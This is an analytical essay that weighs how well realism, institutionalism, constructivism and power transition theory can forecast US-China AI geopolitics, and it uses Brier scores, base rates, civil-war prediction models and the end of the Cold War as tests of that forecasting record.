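# The limits of international relations theory for forecasting the geopolitics of AI

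## What the theories say and what counts as a forecast

International relations theory is the branch of political science concerned with why states fight, trade and sign treaties. Scholars developed most of it in the twentieth century, with the world wars and the Cold War in mind. Scholars and officials now use it to judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) will set off an arms race, whether rivals can agree on safety rules, and whether a change in who leads the technology could cause a war. How far to trust those judgements depends on how well the theories have predicted events so far, and on how closely AI resembles the things scholars designed them to explain.

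Much of the argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economies and states at least as much as the industrial revolution did. One form of it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work. Definitions of AGI vary, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, leaves the choice of definition to each contributor. Most contributors meant a system that does valuable tasks at least as well as a person, over a general range, with some autonomy. That leaves plenty of room for disagreement about whether a forecast of AGI has come true.

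### One question, four answers

Ahead of the meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in September 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, put the chance that the two countries would agree to limit the development of advanced AI before 2029 at 9%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of strong limits. Under its proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to today's safe applications.

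As of early December 2026, the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to slow its development. Their September summit in Washington produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a date for further talks, but no major breakthrough (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). None of this commits either country to slower development (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*). Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed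 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A week later, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

Realism is the family of theories in which states compete for power and security with no world government above them. Because nobody can enforce a promise between great powers or rescue a state that has misjudged its rival, each state relies on its own strength relative to others. When one state arms to be safe, its rival cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence, and arms in reply. Realists call this the security dilemma, and Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*,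 treats it as a useful starting point for military AI. Realists do not expect states to agree to limits that seriously constrain them, since a cap on training, for example, would keep the second-place state in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, reasons this way about Beijing but still thinks a deal is possible, and argues that Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. American officials also think in relative terms. Bessent has warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Realists can accept an incident hotline, because it reduces neither side's power.

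Liberal institutionalists accept that states are selfish and that no world government exists, but think that trade, institutions and domestic politics can make cooperation last. In their account, states often have something to gain together but hold back because they fear the other side will cheat. An institution that inspects, reports and brings the same governments together every year makes cheating visible and gives governments more to lose by it. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, apply this argument to AI, noting that a state with laxer rules might gain an edge, which encourages others to loosen theirs, so a common standard could benefit them all. Such cooperation does not require trust, and Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable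 brakes.

A toy calculation shows how much an agreement to hold back depends on inspection. Each state gets 3 points a year when both hold back and 1 when both race, and a state that races while the other holds back gets 5. A state that cheats gets 5 once, then 1 a year after the agreement collapses. Holding back is the better choice only if the state values next year's points at least half (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) as much as this year's. If the cheating goes unnoticed for a second year, the threshold rises to the square root of one half, about 0.71. People who expect AGI to settle the whole contest would set the reward for racing alone higher, say at 20 instead of 5. Even with detection after one year, the threshold would then be 17/19, about 0.89, which few governments are patient enough to meet.

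An institutionalist would therefore say that states can agree to limit AI, provided that outsiders can check the limits. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that many such limits exist, because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical and serious inspection would require access to a state's military and economic secrets. They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, which would be much less restrictive than a cap.

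Constructivists argue that shared ideas, identities and norms shape what states want and fear. A British AI programme as strong as China's, for example, would not alarm Washington in the same way. When leaders describe a technology as a race, a weapon or a common danger, and officials and the public adopt that description, it affects which policies seem reasonable. Burton, whose research takes this approach, argues that talk of existential threat from AI serves political and commercial purposes, such as winning money for military projects. For constructivists, then, US-Chinese limits on AI depend on whether the two governments come to see uncontrolled AI as a shared danger. At Shenzhen, Xi called for keeping the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*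 (2026). A constructivist could read the agreement on human involvement in military decisions as an emerging norm, but it could also be empty talk. Constructivism offers little help in predicting when a norm will take hold, so it is the hardest of the schools to turn into a forecast with a date.

Power transition theory makes a narrower claim, that major war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state approaches the strength of the dominant one. The dominant state wrote the rules of the international order in its own favour. Because countries grow at different speeds, a challenger that dislikes those rules can catch up and gain a real chance of overturning them by force. The leader sees this coming and may be tempted to fight early. Researchers in this tradition commonly treat the two as equals once the challenger has 80% of the leader's power. At that point, China might accept limits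 if it were satisfied with the international order, but would see them as a trap if it were not.

Whether China is near parity in AI depends on what one measures. Metaculus forecasters expected the American lead at the start of 2027 to be about two months (1.85 to 2.31) on each of three benchmark measures, but Bessent told CNBC that China's chipmakers were probably "many years behind". The theory's last step is also open to dispute. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a huge AI advantage would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, because the defender has too many ways to keep some of its weapons usable and the attacker can never test its plan.

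### Three shared assumptions

The four schools disagree about motives and mechanisms. They have more in common in what they take for granted:

1. Power changes gradually. States have years in which to notice a shift and to arm, find allies or bargain.
2. Governments can observe capabilities. They may misjudge a rival's intentions, but they can count its tanks, factories and missiles roughly right.
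3. People make the decisions. Leaders, officials and voters do the fearing and the bargaining.

Power transition theory depends most on the first assumption, since a challenger that jumped from far behind to far ahead in a year would spend almost no time in the dangerous period of near parity. Institutionalism needs the second, because states can't punish cheating they don't detect. Constructivism depends least on these two, but it needs people to hold the norms and identities it describes. Burton comes close to stating the third outright, saying that the theories have explanatory power for AI on the assumption that the technology is surrounded by human, social and political systems, which scholars already know a good deal about.

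Scholars disagree about whether AI breaks these assumptions. According to Tallberg and colleagues, some think systems that make decisions autonomously are categorically different from earlier technologies, while others see AI as similar to the steam engine and electricity and think those cases offer lessons for it.

### Flat forecasts, conditional forecasts and retrodictions

A flat forecast states what will happen, preferably with a date. Miles Brundage makes one in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, predicting that by 2027 AI will be capable of most economically valuable tasks that people do on a computer. The 9% forecast for a US–China agreement is also flat, but it includes a probability. Journalists and analysts usually don't give a number. Just before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, called a sweeping agreement to slow AI "unlikely".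 There has been no such agreement so far, which fits that judgment well. But one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 35%, and without a deadline the statement can never be proved wrong.

Theories mostly yield conditional forecasts, which state what will follow if certain conditions hold. An example is "If a deal would leave China permanently second, China will refuse it." To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, an analyst has to estimate how likely the condition is. Suppose an analyst thinks that limits on AI have a 50% chance if a serious AI accident happens before 2029 and a 2% chance if none does, and gives the accident a 20% chance. The unconditional forecast is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 11.6%. Most of that figure depends on the guess about accidents, which the theory of cooperation does not help estimate. If no accident occurs, the 50% estimate goes untested.

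A retrodiction derives a past event from a theory. It is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because the theorist already knows what happened. For example, a realist can derive the AI incident channel from the fact that it requires no state to give up power, an institutionalist from the shared interest in avoiding accidents, and a constructivist from a growing sense of common danger. A power transition theorist can say that a challenger who is not very dissatisfied would accept it. Because the channel fits all four schools, it gives no reason to prefer any of them. Officials who use a theory to choose policies are forecasting, even though some theorists reply that theory exists to explain and need not forecast.

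### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions a forecaster answered. Here *p* is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that is the score of a forecaster who knows nothing and reports complete uncertainty.

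Because errors are squared, overconfidence worsens the score severely. An expert who says 90% every time and is right seven times in ten averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%. More generally, if events of some kind happen with frequency *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't control the second part, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so nobody can expect to gain by giving a probability other than the one they believe.

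Treaty forecasts show how scoring works in practice and where it misleads. An early version of Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* put the chance at 1% for 2025. There was no treaty, so the forecast received a Brier score of 0.0001, which is superb, but almost anyone would have got that question right. The 2030 part of the same question is more of a test. The forecast in a later version, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), was 19%, which will score about 0.04 if there is no treaty and 0.66 if there is. Even then, a single outcome proves little, since events with a 19% chance happen about one time in five.

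Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Metaculus' near-identical question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed*, gave a figure of 35% for 2030. Some of the gap makes sense, because a president can sign a treaty that the Senate never approves, in which case the country never becomes a party. The gap may also be partly noise, as only 19 people had answered.

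### Base rates

For rare events, a score of 0.25 is too easy to beat. A base rate is how often an event of a given kind has happened in the past, and the simplest reasonable forecast is to repeat it. If something happens in one year out of ten, a person who knows nothing else and says 10% every year will average 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. A theorist who scores 0.15 on the same events has done worse than that person, despite beating the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%.

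The hard part is choosing the kind. For the question about limits before 2029, one could use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the two superpowers first capped their long-range missiles in 1972. One agreement in 23 years is a rate of about 4% a year, or 8.5% over the two years that remain. If the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests counts as the first limit, the wait was 14 years and the two-year figure rises to about 14%. Both estimates rest on a single pair of rivals, so the first one's closeness to the 9% on Metaculus is little reason to trust it.

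Other choices of reference class give very different answers. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities. If the class includes any international AI initiative, some agreement is close to certain. If it includes only cases in which great-power rivals jointly cap a technology on which their civilian economies depend, it is hard to name a single case, and the base rate is near zero. A realist will choose the second class and an institutionalist something nearer the first, so their theoretical disagreement affects the forecast before anyone calculates a base rate.

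## Whether international relations theory is meant to predict

Many theorists don't think their theories should be judged by how well they predict events. The best-known argument for this view comes from Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave realism its modern form. If Waltz was right, a realist's wrong forecast about AI isn't necessarily evidence against realism, but realism also can't provide officials with forecasts.

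### Explaining patterns but not events

Waltz started from the usual realist premise that no government stands above states, and assumed that each state is a single actor that wants to survive. From this Waltz derived a general tendency for states to balance, which means arming or allying against a state that grows too strong. The theory is supposed to explain why states in similar positions behave alike despite their internal differences. Waltz thought that explaining why two states in the same position behave differently requires a theory of foreign policy, which would look inside them. In the 1979 book, Waltz compared asking why a state made a certain move on a certain day to asking the theory of gravity to explain the path of a falling leaf.

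The comparison with a falling leaf is fair up to a point. Physicists don't reject the theory of gravity because it can't predict a leaf's path on its own. But they trust the theory because they have also used it to predict eclipses, where wind and air resistance don't matter. International relations theory can't be tested this way, because domestic politics matters too much in every pair of states. The comparison therefore offers a reason to excuse the theory's failed predictions, but no examples of successful ones.

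Waltz also made predictions. In the early 1990s he expected NATO to fade away and Japan to become a nuclear power, but by 2024 NATO had doubled its membership and Japan still had no nuclear weapons. In 2000 he wrote that other states would one day balance against American power but that the theory could not predict when, so the forecast can't be proved wrong.

Other realists wanted more specific predictions. According to Jackson, in *Analyticism*, almost all the debate over Waltz's book has been an effort to make a deliberately spare theory yield falsifiable predictions about particular states. Scholars added leaders' perceptions, domestic politics and the incentives of individual countries. These additions make the forecasts more useful, but each one also gives the theorist another factor to adjust after the event. Waltz's original version implies that states will eventually balance against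 whoever leads in AI, but it does not predict whether Germany will build its own models or buy American ones, which is the kind of forecast government ministers want.

### Prediction as the test of an explanation

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. In their account, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and prior conditions, and the same deduction made beforehand would have predicted the event. On this view, a scholar who insists that no amount of information would have let anyone foresee a war has not fully explained it.

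The economist Milton Friedman made a similar demand on different grounds in a 1953 essay, arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the things it is meant to cover, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. This standard ought to suit realists, who assume that states are single actors. That assumption is plainly false, but Friedman would have accepted it as long as the predictions came true. Friedman also accepted predictions about the past, provided that nobody had yet made the observations. A theorist could, for example, test a theory by predicting what a closed archive will show about a crisis, without waiting for another crisis.

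Hempel's symmetry between explanation and prediction has well-known exceptions. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave an example of explanation without prediction. Paresis, a form of brain damage, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the syphilis, even though the best prediction beforehand was that the patient would not develop it. Similarly, great-power war may require two states of nearly equal strength, even though most such pairs never fight.

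This example shows that a theory can explain an outcome without predicting single cases, but not that it can explain without predicting anything. Only people with syphilis get paresis, so knowing that a patient has syphilis raises the probability of paresis. A theory that explains why wars happen should likewise help forecasters assign higher probabilities of war to some places and lower ones to others. Over enough cases, the difference would show up in their Brier scores. Waltz's example of the falling leaf doesn't answer this weaker demand.

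*Not Everyone Will Be Taken into the Future?* (Istomin, 2024) reviews why theorists still resist prediction. Prediction fits badly with theories that interpret or criticise the world, or set out how it should be, and much constructivist work is interpretive. Theorists who aim to explain often object that social life is fundamentally unpredictable. Istomin thinks this reluctance holds the field back, and that theory will contribute more to forecasting only once theorists care more about forecasts.

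### Scenarios in place of predictions

In "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems" (2000), Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber started from the premise that international politics is unpredictable. They argued that decades of well-funded research had produced few generalisations that were both reliable and interesting. For example, it is true but almost trivial that neighbours fight more often than distant states. They attributed this lack to the subject itself, in which small accidents can send events down different paths, several causes often have to coincide, and people learn from experience and change how they act. They considered evolutionary biology a better model than physics, since biologists explain how a species arose without claiming that anyone could have predicted it. Instead of predictions, they proposed scenarios, which are plausible stories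 about the future, each with signs to watch for.

They were right about the difficulties, but their conclusion is too strong. Small disturbances also affect the atmosphere, yet meteorologists give useful probabilities for several days ahead. Accidents limit how far ahead and how precisely anyone can forecast. How much skill is possible within those limits has to be measured, and in forecasting tournaments some people have beaten simple baselines on political questions about a year ahead. Scenarios without probabilities can't be measured in this way, because a set of four scenarios for AI in 2035 will always include a correct one if one of them is vague enough.

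Twenty years later, Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues (2021), in *International studies in an unpredictable world*, checked what scholars had done about this. They coded articles from a large database of international relations research and separated general predictions (such as "democracies rarely fight each other") from predictions about concrete situations. More articles now set out to predict, but the share that dealt with a concrete situation was small and hadn't grown. Even fewer described how events would unfold or named a period, so the scenarios and dated forecasts that would have tested the alternative remained rare.

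### What civil-war models caught

Great powers rarely fight each other, so statisticians have tested prediction mainly on civil wars, which begin several times a year. Civil wars are easier to predict because there are far more cases to learn from. Failure to predict them would therefore be discouraging for anyone trying to forecast relations between the United States and China, but success would not show that such forecasts are possible.

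Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, argued that scholars of civil war had found many statistically significant relationships but very little that helped to anticipate a war. A significant pattern is one that would be unlikely to appear by chance, but it may still be too small to be useful. Suppose that civil wars start in 2% of years in oil-exporting countries and in 1% elsewhere. With 3,500 yearly observations of each kind, a gap this large would appear by chance less than one time in a thousand. Yet knowing which countries export oil improves a forecaster's Brier score only from 0.01478 to 0.01475, and 98 in 100 oil-exporter years still pass without a new war. Even if scholars did not build their models to predict, governments take advice from these scholars, and according to *The perils of policy by p-value* that advice generally rests on statistical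 significance.

A later test shows how few wars such a model can pick out. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) took the most cited model in the field, published by James Fearon and David Laitin in 2003, and used its data up to 1999 to forecast the next ten years. This was an out-of-sample test, meaning that it used data that played no part in building the model. In those ten years, 33 civil wars began. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of war, the model predicted 2 of them and raised no false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, it predicted 15 and raised 256 false alarms.

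Their test was harsh, however. They let each country's risk build up from year to year until a war broke out, then compared that running total with what happened in a single year. Both successes at the 50% threshold were in Nigeria, whose running total had climbed from 15% to 54% after four quiet years. The same procedure produced 81 expected wars instead of 33, an excess that mostly reflects the procedure rather than Fearon and Laitin's model. Even a good forecast of a rare event should seldom pass 50%. A fairer comparison is with the base rate. The 33 wars came from roughly 1,300 country-years, or about 2.5%. Forecasting 2.5% for every country in every year would have scored about 0.025, and forecasting 1% would have scored within 0.001 of that. The model scored 0.029. With yearly risks it would probably have done better, but no country that had a war would have come anywhere near 50%.

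### A better result, and what happened to it

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010) reported much greater success with only four variables. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues built the model for a CIA-funded task force to forecast civil wars, collapses of democracy and other breakdowns two years ahead. They compared 117 countries on the way to a breakdown with 351 stable ones from the same regions and years, and kept only variables that helped tell the two groups apart. The four variables were the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. The most dangerous regimes were partial democracies with bitterly divided factions, whose odds of a breakdown were more than 30 times those of a full autocracy. Inequality, ethnic diversity and oil, which earlier theorists had favoured, added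 nothing once these four were in the model.

For the years 1995 to 2004, the model was re-estimated each year from earlier data and used to rank every eligible country by risk. Of the 21 breakdowns, 18 came in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth two years before. That fifth also included 233 country-years that stayed stable, so only about 7% of the warnings came true. The ranking is still useful to someone with a limited budget for prevention, because that rate was about 24 times the 0.3% rate in the other four fifths.

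The test wasn't entirely independent, because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen their four variables using data that ran up to 2003. This may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tried the model on other periods and found that its accuracy peaked in the years of the original test. It performed relatively poorly afterwards, and the Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe, explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. If they change within a decade or two even without AI, forecasters should be cautious about applying twentieth-century relationships to a period of transformative AI.

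### Forecasting deaths month by month

Newer systems use far more data. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which uses machine learning to forecast deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. PRIO (2025) reported that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024 and six of those of 2023. But wars tend to last, so repeating the previous year's list would also get many of them right, and PRIO's announcement does not include figures for that comparison.

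An earlier set of civil-war forecasts, made in 2010, also held up fairly well. PRIO's *Can We Predict Civil War?* reports that 30% of the wars from 2010 to 2018 had a forecast probability of at least 50%, and nearly 70% had one of at least 30%. False alarms were rare, at 0.6% for the higher threshold and 3.5% for the lower. Much of this success came from distinguishing countries that sometimes have civil wars from countries that never do, which is easier than predicting when the next one will start.

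*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier contest to forecast changes in the number of conflict deaths, in which most models did worse than a forecast of no change. Even sophisticated models missed outbreaks of violence in peaceful places. In the next contest, teams from 13 institutions had to give probabilities for a range of possible death tolls. This is much more useful than a single average, since an average of 10 deaths might mean 10 for certain or a 1% chance of 1,000. As of February 2025, eight months into the forecasting year, PRIO ranked its own benchmark, Conflictology, first. It essentially assumes that the coming months will look like the recent past.

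For the first half of 2023, the main VIEWS system forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares of land, about 55 km across, along the border between Kenya and Somalia. The actual number of such squares was 7, and the rival system presented in *The geometry of conflict* (2026) forecast 8. According to that paper, the VIEWS map closely resembled a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths.

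The best conflict forecasters do well mainly when conditions don't change. The equivalent forecast for US–Chinese limits on AI is that there will still be no agreement next year. That forecast has been right every year so far, but it can't identify a year in which the two countries will reach an agreement.

### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has made much bolder claims for prediction. His model, developed in the 1980s, forecasts the outcome of a single negotiation. Experts list everyone with influence on the issue, place each player's preferred outcome on a scale, usually from 0 to 100, and score how much influence each player has and how much each cares. A computer then simulates rounds of bargaining, in which players work out whom they could gain by challenging and some make concessions. The simulation ends when nobody expects to gain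 from another round.

The first forecast can be calculated by hand. Each player has a position on a scale from 0, meaning no limits on AI training, to 100, meaning a strict cap with inspections. Each player's weight is its influence multiplied by how much it cares about the issue. With invented numbers, AI companies at position 5 might have a weight of 5,400, the White House at 10 a weight of 6,000, Beijing at 40 a weight of 4,500, and worried members of Congress at 80 a weight of 2,100. If the weights are added from the bottom of the scale, the running total passes 9,000, half of the full total, at the White House. The first forecast is therefore 10, which means almost no limits, though later rounds may change it.

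Supporters often say that the model is right 90% of the time. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who reported in the 1990s that forecasts made with a version of the model had been about that accurate. He also reported that analysts who worked without it were right about as often but made vaguer forecasts. Bueno de Mesquita has also published successful forecasts. In a 1984 article, he named Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as the likely winners of the struggle to succeed Iran's leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, five years before Khomeini died.

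Critics doubt the 90% figure for several reasons. Many of the forecasts were secret or belonged to paying clients, so outsiders can't count the misses. The figure also means little unless we know how hard the questions were, because someone who always predicts the status quo can also be right 90% of the time. And some of the accuracy comes from the experts who supply the inputs. *The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson and colleagues, compared bargaining models on a common set of disputes over European laws. Forecasts close to a weighted average of what the players wanted did better than those from most of the elaborate models. Most of the accuracy may come from asking well-informed people who wants what, and how badly. That would be a modest but practical lesson for AI, though it helps only once a negotiation has begun and the players are known.

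### One AI forecast from each school

The four schools may still be able to produce forecasts, but this evidence shows that someone has to write the forecasts down, with dates, before the event. This is hard because most schools can explain opposite outcomes, and realism is the clearest case. If India builds its own advanced AI for fear of depending on Washington, a realist can call this balancing. If India signs up for American chips and models instead, a realist can call it bandwagoning, since weaker states often join the strongest one for protection or a share of the gains. Waltz expected balancing to be the normal response, but later realists have given reasons for both. Unless they say in advance which states are strong enough to balance, neither choice by India will count against their theory.

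Suppose a reader gives a version of realism that predicts balancing a 50% chance of being right about AI, and that balancing has a probability of 80% if that version is right and 40% if it is wrong. If states then join the leader, the reader's confidence should fall to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. If realism and every alternative allow both outcomes equally, the reader's confidence stays at 50% whatever happens.

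Power transition theory has a different problem because its conditions, parity and dissatisfaction, are hard to specify. China may be at parity on benchmark scores but far from it on chips, so a theorist who waits until after a crisis to choose the measure, or to decide whether China was dissatisfied, can always make the theory fit.

The forecasts below are one way to commit each school to specific predictions in advance. A school's supporters might prefer different dates or numbers, and one wrong forecast would lower confidence in the school without refuting it.

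| School | Forecast | What would count against it | Opposite outcome the school can also explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | If American firms still lead in 2030, at least three of the five next-largest economies will be paying for advanced AI that Washington cannot switch off. | Three or more of the five have no such programme and rely on American models, even for military work. | States join the leader because they are too weak to resist or hope to profit. |
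| Liberal institutionalism | If the US and China both accept by 2029 that inspectors can check a limit on AI training without seeing military secrets, they will sign one by 2032. | Both accept that inspection works, and there is still no agreement at the end of 2032. | The race goes on because the prize for cheating is too large or leaders are too impatient. |
| Constructivism | If American and Chinese leaders keep endorsing human control over major military operations, neither country will openly give such a decision to AI before 2031, even if this costs it speed. | A government that still endorses the rule breaks it openly and pays no noticeable political price. | A government breaks the rule but makes excuses, which suggests that the norm still matters. |
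| Power transition theory | If China passes 80% of American AI capability while still dissatisfied, on measures that scholars fix now, the two will have more armed crises in the next ten years than in the ten before. | China passes 80% while still dissatisfied, and armed crises become no more frequent. | Peace, if scholars decide afterwards that China was satisfied, or an early attack by the US before parity. |

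## The failure to foresee the end of the Cold War

None of the main schools had made dated forecasts like these about the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that began in the late 1940s. Kitchen (2010) writes in *Understanding the End of the Cold War* that academics in the field had "almost universally failed to predict" its end. This failure is a single case, but it is more relevant to the United States and China than the civil-war forecasts are, because it concerned two nuclear-armed great powers.

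Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In December 1987 he and the American president, Ronald Reagan, signed a treaty to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and Gorbachev did not send troops to save them. Germany reunited in 1990 and stayed in NATO. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup that failed within days, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had split into 15 countries. People died in Romania, the Caucasus and elsewhere, but the superpowers never fought each other.

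Singer's *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War* distinguishes the end of the Soviet state, the end of the armed rivalry, and the change in Soviet foreign policy that linked them. Several people foresaw one of these and missed the others.

### Gaddis's criticism

The American historian John Lewis Gaddis made the best-known attack on the field in "International Relations Theory and the End of the Cold War", an article in the journal *International Security* (1992/93). Gaddis argued that the event was so important that any approach claiming foresight should have seen it coming, and that none had. He examined three:

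- Behavioural scholars count what they can observe, such as wars, alliances and arms spending, and look for regularities across many cases. Gaddis's main example was J. David Singer, who had founded a large project to collect statistics on wars since 1816. Work of this kind projects past patterns forward, so it gave no warning that this rivalry was about to break its pattern.
- Structural scholars reason from the distribution of power. Waltz thought a world of two superpowers was unusually stable and likely to last. Others expected that if the balance did shift a great deal, the result would probably be a major war.
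- Evolutionary scholars look for trends or cycles over decades and centuries. Some believed that struggles for world leadership came round about once a century, which put the next one well into the twenty-first. Those who saw a slow trend away from great-power war came closer, but a slow trend doesn't point to 1989.

Gaddis blamed this failure on the model of science that international relations scholars had copied. They wanted something like Newton's physics, with a few variables and fixed laws, at a time when natural scientists were paying more attention to systems that nobody can predict far ahead. He concluded that the "scientific" approach had forecast no better than historians' traditional methods of narrative, analogy and judgement.

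This argument has two problems. First, if world politics is as unpredictable as Gaddis believed, failing to predict one event isn't evidence of bad methods. Second, nearly everyone failed to foresee the end of the Cold War, including historians, so the failure doesn't show whose methods were worse. Singer mentions Paul Kennedy, who predicted in 1987 that the Soviet empire would continue as a heavily armed superpower. Stephanson points out in *Simplicissimus* that Gaddis himself had celebrated the stability of the Cold War in *The Long Peace* just as it was ending.

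### Whether anyone was looking

Ted Hopf replied to Gaddis in the same journal in 1993. He blamed the sociology of the profession more than the theories, saying it had kept scholars from asking whether the Cold War might end. Singer, whom Gaddis had criticized, also replied, and agreed that few behavioural scholars were studying the Soviet Union. Most were looking for patterns across many states and a century or more. Singer had talked with colleagues for years about studying how armed rivalries wind down, but none of them did it. He also thought that grants, jobs and security clearances rewarded people who assumed the Soviet threat would last.

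This fairly explains why nobody made the forecast, but it doesn't show that the theories would have produced a good one. Singer's claim that rigorous researchers would have noticed first, had they looked, can't be checked. A study of past rivalries probably couldn't have contributed more than a base rate either, since few of them had involved two nuclear-armed superpowers.

*Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?* (Cox, 2009) blamed specialists on the Soviet Union. Most had elaborate theories of the Soviet system as a living alternative to market capitalism, which led them to conclude that it would probably endure whatever its problems. If Cox is right, a theorist of world politics who relied on these specialists would have reached the wrong answer even with a sound theory. Gaddis identified another bad input in *The New Cold War History* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 1998),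 arguing that nuclear weapons were so awesome that people came to measure world power almost entirely by them. By that measure, the Soviet Union was still the equal of the United States in 1985.

### The conditional forecast from democratic peace

The political scientists James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett defended the field's record in *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies* (1996). They argued that a scientific prediction is a conditional forecast, and that Gaddis was asking for prophecies. They thought several methods had done well, including Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model. Their main example was democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies rarely or never fight each other. It implies that if the autocratic side in a confrontation becomes more democratic, tension should fall.

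Russett had applied this idea to the Soviet Union before 1989. In a 1981 textbook, he and Harvey Starr warned that liberalisation could revive separatist movements and break up the country. In mid-1988 Russett wrote that relations would begin to change once each side saw the other's government as reflecting the consent of its people. Even Gaddis had asked in 1987 whether more democracy in the Soviet Union might end the Cold War, and answered that "stranger things have happened."

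The order of events only partly supports this account. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries from 1 (most free) to 7, gave the Soviet Union 7 for both political rights and civil liberties in 1986, 6 and 5 by 1988, and 3 for both at the end of 1990. Most of the improvement therefore came after the missile treaty of 1987, around the time Germany reunited and before the Soviet Union broke up. Democratisation can't have caused the early thaw, though it may have made the later settlement easier. Soviet liberalisation was also the hard part to forecast, and the theory gave no reason to expect it.

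Ray and Russett made another forecast in 1996 that has held up better. They wrote that if Russia became more autocratic, as some reports suggested it already was, its relations with the United States should suffer. Both happened. Realists can also explain the decline in relations by NATO's expansion and Russia's recovery, so the outcome doesn't settle which theory is right, but Ray and Russett did publish their forecast beforehand.

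### Soviet decline or new ideas

The American political scientist William Wohlforth argued that realism could explain the Soviet retreat after all. In his account, a declining state can lash out, hold fast or retrench, which means cutting its commitments abroad to save money for recovery at home. In *Ideology and the Cold War*, Wohlforth (2000) maintained that realist theories favour retrenchment when the declining state is already the weaker one. Such a state would lose a war, especially a nuclear one, and it can't split its rival's alliances when two states are so much stronger than the rest. The United States also had little reason for the early strike that power transition theorists fear, because its challenger was falling behind.

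The documents support Wohlforth well on motive. Gorbachev told the Soviet leadership in 1986 that another round of the arms race would end in defeat because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". Later research showed that the Soviet economy was in worse shape than outsiders had realised, and that East Germany was virtually bankrupt by November 1989. A crackdown there would have cut off the Western credit it needed to survive.

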